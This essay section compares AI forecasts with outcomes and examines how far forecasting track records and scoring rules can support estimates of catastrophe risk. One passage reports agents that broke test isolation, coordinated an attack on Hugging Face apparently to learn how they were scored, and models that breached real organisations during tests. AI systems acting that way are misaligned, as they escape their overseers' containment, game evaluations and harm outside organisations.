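Forecasts of what AI can do are much easier to check than forecasts of the damage it will cause. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, predicted how AI would develop over the next five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was right about most of it, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy three years earlier than he had predicted. But the increase he expected in AI-generated propaganda had not appeared. Second Thoughts quotes an acknowledgement that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". So this harm came late or not at all, although the technology came early. These judgments are about propaganda in general and don't measure how many votes it changed.

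The AI Digest survey covered risk as well as progress. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that it would raise each rating during 2025.

| Danger | Possible change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Low to medium | 60% | Raised |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Raised |
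| AI acting autonomously | Low to medium | 65% | Raised |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

If the first three rises were independent, respondents would have given all three about a 12% chance of happening. That is mild evidence that even a worried group underestimated how soon AI would become dangerous. However, these ratings are OpenAI's judgments of what a model could help someone do, and a company can raise one as a precaution before anybody is hurt.

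Biology was the clearest case of a capability arriving early. Epoch AI says many respondents doubted that AI could help people without advanced training create biological weapons, and that GPT-5.2 seems able to do so. A separate July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had already crossed a threshold that most of its experts had not expected before 2030. The 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters in that study thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. That forecast hasn't been tested. Even a fivefold increase would only raise a yearly risk of 0.3% to 1.5%, so several years without such an epidemic would be unsurprising.

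AI hacking has progressed from a capability to actual intrusions. AI 2027 predicted that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. When the AI Futures Project graded this prediction in February 2026, it thought AI was already very useful to human hackers but wasn't sure how well AI could hack alone.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations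 during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

None of three earlier forecasting efforts directly predicted that an AI would break into a company. The AI Digest's respondents gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for autonomy, but OpenAI could have done so without any incident. AI 2027 predicted skilled hacking agents but gave no probability that they would attack an outside company. It also expected misbehaviour in ordinary use to be milder in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024, though its authors list the "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample. One crux in the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried specialists was about AI that copies itself and avoids being shut down, which is related to breaking into a company but not the same.

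It is hard to say how much the break-ins should change anyone's estimate without a probability written down beforehand. Suppose a worried researcher would have given such an incident by 2026 a 60% chance and a sceptic 20%. The incident would then triple the odds that the worried researcher's view of AI is right rather than the sceptic's. But both numbers are guesses made after the event, when hindsight makes the worried view look more prescient than it was. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so their behaviour is good evidence that AI systems will go beyond the limits set for them in pursuit of a task, but much weaker evidence that they want power for its own sake.

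### When faster progress means more risk

If superforecasters underestimated AI's progress, they may have underestimated its dangers too. But a capable AI would cause a catastrophe only if it had harmful aims or people used it for harm, safeguards failed, and nobody could contain the damage. Forecasters could judge the likelihood of those conditions correctly even if they misjudged when capable AI will arrive.

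Aschenbrenner put the probability of all six of Carlsmith's steps happening at 0.5%, assuming only a 25% chance that the technology would arrive by 2070. But in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2027. If he had raised the 25% to 100% and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen to 2%, still below Carlsmith's original 5%.

The superforecasters who estimated the same steps had less to correct. Changing their estimates for the technology's arrival (80%) and the incentives to build it (90%) to 100% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Their total was low mostly because they gave a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar AI disaster would grow until it disempowered humanity, and test scores provide very little evidence about that.

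The speed of AI progress can also affect the later steps. If each model replaces the last within months, developers have less time to find faults and governments have less time to write rules. But better AI might help people repair software or detect an outbreak. LEAP's specialists thought the lost time would matter much more than this help. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

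These figures give a rough size for the correction. A forecaster who accepts them, ignores moderate progress and gives rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate the risk at 3.6%. If she raised that chance to 50% because of recent surprises, her estimate would rise to 6%. That is an increase of about half a log-odds unit, compared with the 1.8 units that separated specialists from superforecasters on this question in the XPT. Fast progress is therefore a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, but on these numbers it closes less than a third of the gap.

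### What a track record can support

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful because forecasters can demonstrate skill at them. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued in October 2026, they argue that this skill does not support estimates of the probability of extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that estimates of extinction by AI have none of these.

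Forecasting AI risk from past cases is difficult because it is unclear which cases belong in the reference class. Theory can sometimes support a forecast instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroid impacts, where it does. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe will occur, even though nobody has recorded one. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, and no comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this method much weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the comparison doesn't address loss of control.

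A forecaster's track record on other topics can't show that their AI forecasts are reliable if the skill doesn't carry over to AI. For example, if someone who is excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it.

Even a record on rare events would reveal little if we judged it by the usual scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the correct probability is *p* and someone says *q*, then on average the mistake adds:

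**extra penalty = (q − p)²**

Saying 1% when 0.01% is right therefore costs (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. Saying 60% when 50% is right costs 0.01, a hundred times as much, although the first forecaster has overstated the danger by a factor of 100. The logarithmic score, which penalises people by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, treats small probabilities differently:

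| Stated probability | Correct probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with correct probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the correct probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that the first would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and a trillion to have the same chance of a better Brier score. The forecasters' methods differ on only one question in a hundred, and the effect on their scores is tiny compared with the variation due to luck on the other 99. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply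 empirically undetectable".

A few hundred questions could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events in general. Instead of comparing total scores, we could collect only the events she put at 1% and count how many happened. Suppose she gave 1% to 300 independent events whose real chance was 0.01%. There is a 97% chance that none of them would happen. If 1% had been right, that chance would be only 5%. We can't test estimates of AI extinction this way because nobody can find 300 comparable cases, and being good at estimating rare storms or coups may not help.

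The logarithmic score also gives forecasters a reason to avoid very low probabilities, because one who says 0% can never recover if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the rational choice for someone unsure between several small probabilities is the higher end of the range. Strictly, the best report is the average. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should say about 0.5%, which is proportionally closer to the high end but is also the correct probability for them to act on. Forecasters have an opposite incentive too, since nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of the world, and Astral Codex Ten mentions the suspicion that superforecasters lean low for this reason. The XPT paid people for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, which should have weakened both incentives.

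Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard these probabilities and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They place the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI, since restrictions limit people's freedom. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that, as they also claim, restrictions would probably increase the danger. By this reasoning, policies should also make sense if the risk is high.

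Defence planners face a similar problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that they prepare for a war without first agreeing on how probable it is. They choose plausible, serious scenarios and work out responses. This avoids false precision, but money spent on one scenario can't be spent on another, so planners still have to judge roughly how likely each one is.

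When a government decides whether to adopt a safety measure, it implicitly judges how likely a catastrophe is, even if it refuses to name a probability. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The measure pays for itself if the risk is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that. Either XPT group's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would justify the measure, but an estimate of 0.01% would not. If the measure cost $100 million instead, it would break even at 0.001%, and the government could adopt it without deciding which forecasters to believe.
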